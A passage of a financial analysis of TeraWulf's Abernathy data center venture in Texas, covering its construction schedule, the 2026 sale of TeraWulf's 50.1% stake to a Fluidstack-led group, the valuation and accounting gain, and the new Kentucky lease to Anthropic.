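In its annual results of February 26, 2026, TeraWulf scheduled delivery of the Abernathy building for the second half of the year. On May 8, in its first-quarter results, TeraWulf (2026) narrowed the target to the fourth quarter and wrote that construction was progressing. Fluidstack's lease could therefore no longer start on September 30, the date assumed in the slides for bond buyers. In August, a month after agreeing to sell its stake, TeraWulf gave no construction update in its second-quarter results.

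There is no evidence that any of the 168 MW was running by early December 2026. That doesn't prove the building was late, because the target quarter runs to December 31 and TeraWulf had less reason to report on a project it was leaving.

Judging by spending, the schedule appeared tight. By the end of March, the venture had spent only about 27% of the building's expected cost, and paying the rest by the end of December would take about $110 million a month. Payments often trail the work, so the building may have been more than 27% complete.

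Lake Mariner offers a comparison because Fluidstack is the tenant of three new buildings there, two of which are the same size as Abernathy. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) is the source for Lake Mariner's status in November.

| Building | Critical IT load | Target in February 2026 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB3, Lake Mariner | 42 MW | Power on in mid-May | Lease began July 13 |
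| CB4, Lake Mariner | 168 MW | Power on in the third quarter | Tenant's equipment powered in two of four halls, the others due by year-end |
| CB5, Lake Mariner | 168 MW | Power on in the fourth quarter | Due by the end of March 2027 |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | Delivery in the second half | Last known target: fourth quarter |

The Lake Mariner buildings ran about two or three months behind the February dates, though turning on the power and starting the lease are separate steps. TeraWulf attributed some of the timing changes to extra work its tenants requested. A similar delay at Abernathy would push delivery into early 2027. The comparison is imperfect because Abernathy has a different builder and Fluidstack leads the project.

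The opening date also affects when Google's backstop begins. According to TeraWulf, finishing CB3 at Lake Mariner activated $600 million of Google's support. At Abernathy, bondholders likewise cannot count on Google's termination fee until the lease begins.

Texas introduced a moratorium on data center approvals while projects like Abernathy were under construction. It would presumably have little effect, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*, which covered construction already under way in the state. Nothing indicates that the moratorium affected Abernathy. The moratorium would be a bigger obstacle to a second phase, for which the partners had announced no tenant or financing.

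### A second power market

Before Abernathy, all of TeraWulf's AI hosting was at Lake Mariner. On its November 2025 earnings call, TeraWulf (2025) presented the Texas project as an expansion of its "geographic footprint and customer base". The geographic part of that claim is sound, because New York's grid and the Southwest Power Pool have separate operators, wholesale prices and procedures for connecting large users. A power shortage or a new state rule in New York would not directly affect a building in Texas.

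TeraWulf had reason to want an alternative because its remaining New York projects were slow. It needs the grid operator's approval for another 250 MW at Lake Mariner. Its other New York site, in Lansing, was still in site plan review in May 2026. TeraWulf now calls this site Lake Hawkeye, apparently a new name for Cayuga, and does not expect it to operate until about 2029.

Although Abernathy reduced TeraWulf's dependence on one grid, it made the company slightly more dependent on Fluidstack. Fluidstack was already renting 378 of the 438 MW at Lake Mariner, or 86%. The other 60 MW went to Core42, an AI cloud company from Abu Dhabi. Adding TeraWulf's share of Abernathy raised Fluidstack's portion to 89%. Google was backing Fluidstack at both sites.

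TeraWulf had a venture outside New York before Abernathy. It owned 25% of Nautilus Cryptomine, a bitcoin mine in Pennsylvania, and sold that stake to its partner, a subsidiary of Talen Energy. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Sells Minority Stake in Nautilus Cryptomine Joint Venture* valued the deal at about $92 million, with $85 million in cash and about $7 million in mining machines and equipment. TeraWulf recorded the sale in 2024, with a gain of $22.6 million, and planned to use the money to support expansion at Lake Mariner. TeraWulf has now agreed twice to sell a stake in an out-of-state venture to its partner and put the money into its own sites.

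### Abernathy's part in the 522 MW

At the end of 2025, TeraWulf advertised 522 MW of contracted critical IT load, made up of 438 MW at Lake Mariner and 84 MW for its 50.1% share of Abernathy.

Counting a proportional share of Abernathy was reasonable, but it combined Lake Mariner capacity, whose rent counts as TeraWulf's own revenue, with capacity whose rent does not. The 84 MW was also never a separate part of the building that TeraWulf could rent out or expand. Without Abernathy, the year-end total falls to 438 MW, all of it in New York.

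### The sale and its price

When TeraWulf (2026) announced the sale to the Fluidstack-led group on July 6, 2026, it promised "a premium to invested capital" but did not give the price or name the other buyers. A month later, it put the price at about $530 million in cash, which is about $80 million, or 18%, more than the $450 million it had invested.

The annual return depends on when TeraWulf is paid. It invested in the last quarter of 2025, so if it was paid in full in the summer of 2026, it would have earned 18% in less than a year. TeraWulf called the price "aggregate cash consideration", which may mean several payments, but it gave no schedule in its August results. If it received the whole sum only in April 2027, for example, the gain would be about 12% a year.

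The accounting gain should be larger than $80 million. TeraWulf had recorded its share of the venture's losses each quarter, which reduced the stake's value on its balance sheet to $424.1 million by the end of June. Selling for $530 million would produce a gain of about $106 million, before fees and any further losses. Roughly $26 million of that would only reverse losses that TeraWulf had already reported.

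In August the sale had been agreed, but no closing had been announced. The third-quarter figures are indirect evidence that it closed by the end of September. TeraWulf had net income of about $710 million, including a gain of about $728 million from the falling value of its warrants, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). Everything else produced a loss of only about $18 million, compared with about $185 million in the second quarter.

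Higher rent explains only part of the improvement. TeraWulf's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings that excludes items such as interest, depreciation and stock-based pay, was a loss of $12.8 million. If those three items had cost the same as in the second quarter, net income would have been about $583 million, roughly $127 million less than TeraWulf reported. A $106 million gain on Abernathy would account for most of the difference.

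This is only a clue, because a drop in share-based pay or some other one-time item could also explain much of the difference. EconoTimes did not mention the sale. TeraWulf's quarterly report (Form 10-Q) is the place to check for the closing date, the cash received and the recorded gain. Until a TeraWulf filing confirms the closing, it is safest to say only that TeraWulf agreed to sell its stake.

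### Whether TeraWulf sold too cheaply

The price of $530 million for 50.1% implies that all of the venture's equity was worth about $1.06 billion. Adding the $1.3 billion of notes gives a value of about $2.36 billion for the project, or $14.0 million per megawatt of critical IT load, well above the $10.4 million per megawatt that the venture had raised in cash.

TeraWulf does not appear to have sold cheaply, based on a rough calculation from its own forecast. The company expects $179 million of rent to remain in 2027 after running costs, land rent and the operating fee. If this amount grew by 3% a year for 25 years and the building was worthless afterward, an owner who paid $2.36 billion would earn about 8.5% a year before borrowing. The venture's bondholders earn 7.25% and have first claim on the assets, so the owner would earn only slightly more for taking greater risk.

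The buyers may have seen more value in it. The building could still earn rent after 25 years, and the venture might be able to refinance its debt at a lower rate. Fluidstack also had a reason to pay more than an outside investor would, because as both tenant and main owner it could keep more of what its customer paid for the site.

Most of TeraWulf's income from the venture was years away. Under the forecast given to bond buyers, its share of the cash that owners could count on through 2031 was only about $41 million. TeraWulf would also have owned half of a building whose debt fell each year. But to benefit from that, it had to get through the rest of construction, cover any shortfall it was responsible for, and get through the refinancing due in 2030. The sale lets it take a profit before facing most of those risks.

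### TeraWulf's reasons for leaving

TeraWulf explained the sale as a move toward projects with "direct ownership, customer relationships, and operational control". Abernathy was weak on all three. Aligned owned the land, Fluidstack dealt with the customer, and TeraWulf's majority could have disappeared when Fluidstack's option to buy more of the venture took effect. TeraWulf was also apparently the only partner to contribute cash, yet was entitled to only about half the profit. In a project of its own, it would still have to supply the equity but would keep all the profit.

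The company also cited simpler accounts, but this benefit is small because the venture took up only two lines in them. Removing the venture also ends a run of reported losses, which came to $22.6 million in the first half of 2026.

Other parts of the announcement are harder to accept. TeraWulf presented the sale as an example of "monetizing mature infrastructure investments", but the building was unfinished and earned no rent. It also cited its ability to originate large campuses, although Fluidstack had started this one and, according to the announcement, would "continue" to lead it.

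TeraWulf had about $3.0 billion of cash and restricted cash at the end of June, after raising $1.2 billion by selling shares in the first half of the year, so it did not need to sell the stake to stay in business. But its plans were expensive, and the main alternatives to selling the stake would have been selling more shares or borrowing more.

The main drawback of the exit is that it delays TeraWulf's geographic diversification. Through Abernathy, the company had expected to own part of a working AI data center outside New York by the end of 2026. Its next AI data center outside the state is due in late 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a serious problem at Lake Mariner or on New York's grid could affect all of its AI rent. TeraWulf also gave up its share of any later growth at Abernathy, though that growth was uncertain.

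Before the sale, TeraWulf owned the larger share of the landlord and had a strong interest in making Fluidstack pay on time. A group led by Fluidstack has less reason to act against Fluidstack, so the requirement to enforce the data center sublease at arm's length matters more to bondholders and Google after the sale.

### The Kentucky lease

On the day it announced its exit, TeraWulf announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude. The site is Justified Data, a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, that TeraWulf had acquired early in 2026. It has about 480 MW of gross capacity and is connected to MISO, the Midwestern grid, so it would replace Texas as TeraWulf's second power market.

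| | Abernathy | Justified Data |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf's ownership | 50.1% | Full |
| Critical IT load | 168 MW | 401 MW |
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Initial lease | 25 years | 20 years |
| Contracted revenue | $9.5 billion | About $19 billion |
| Average revenue per MW a year | $2.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Estimated building cost per MW | $8.1 million | $10–12 million |
| Delivery target | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Late 2027 to second quarter of 2028 |

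TeraWulf gave up 84 MW of contracted load and added 401 MW, which would bring its total to 839 MW. The two deals had separate counterparties, and TeraWulf did not describe either as conditional on the other. Justified would cost $4.0–4.8 billion at $10–12 million per megawatt. The $530 million from the sale would cover only 11–13% of that, although presenting the deals together made the exit look like a change of location. If equity funded about a quarter of the cost, as it did at Abernathy, the proceeds would cover nearly half of TeraWulf's contribution.

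Justified costs more to build than Abernathy, and its rent is higher. Anthropic can extend the lease twice, by five years each time, which TeraWulf says would raise the total to about $33 billion. The two totals are consistent with rent that starts at about $1.8 million per megawatt and rises by a little under 3% a year. Fluidstack's rent at Abernathy was to start at about $1.6 million per megawatt, of which more than $0.2 million would go to the landowner. After land rent, the first year's income would be about 17% of the building cost at Abernathy and 15–18% at Justified. Because these percentages are close, TeraWulf's case for the switch depends on owning the whole project.

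Anthropic leases directly from TeraWulf, without Fluidstack, but TeraWulf still relies on Google. In July, TeraWulf expected unnamed "investment-grade credit" to support the lease. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reported on November 4 that the support came from Google. According to Griffin, the terms are much like those at Abernathy. If Anthropic defaults after the lease begins, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the project's debt. The support ends if Anthropic earns high enough credit ratings of its own.

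The earlier deals may already have involved Anthropic. TeraWulf wrote in July that the Kentucky lease would "further expand" its relationship with Anthropic, although it had never announced a lease with it before. Anthropic could have been using space that Fluidstack rented from TeraWulf, but the wording does not show whether it was Fluidstack's customer at Abernathy.

Full ownership also gives TeraWulf all the construction risk. In November it was still arranging the project's debt, and its contractor, Fluor, was working out a guaranteed maximum price. The first delivery had moved from "the second half of 2027" to late 2027, and the last from early 2028 to the second quarter of that year. Skibell (2026) noted in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that the site has also faced opposition. Outside New York, TeraWulf still has to win over regulators and neighbors, though they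 are different ones.

TeraWulf's other out-of-state sites are further from producing rent. Muskie, in eastern Kentucky, has agreements for up to 1,000 MW of electric service. The first 500 MW is due to start arriving in 2028. The second 500 MW requires new generation, and the gas plant planned for it is not due until 2031. TeraWulf is also buying a power station in Morgantown, Maryland, and expects the first data center there to be operating in 2030.

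### The right to join Fluidstack's next project

The Abernathy agreement also gave TeraWulf an exclusive right to join Fluidstack's next project and own up to 51% of it. The October 2025 announcement listed the project's capacity as about 168 MW, but TeraWulf's results two weeks later listed about 200 MW. The larger number may be gross capacity, since at Lake Mariner's ratio of critical to gross load, 200 MW gross would supply exactly 168 MW to the computers.

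It is unclear what became of this right. TeraWulf did not mention it when announcing the sale or in its August results, which covered sites in Kentucky, New York and Maryland but no new venture with Fluidstack. The right may have ended with the sale, or TeraWulf may have declined to use it. Fluidstack has meanwhile leased two data centers in Indiana from Meridian Arc, which may or may not have counted as its "next" project, depending on the wording of the agreement. Even if the right survives, using it would return TeraWulf to the kind of shared project it has just decided to leave.
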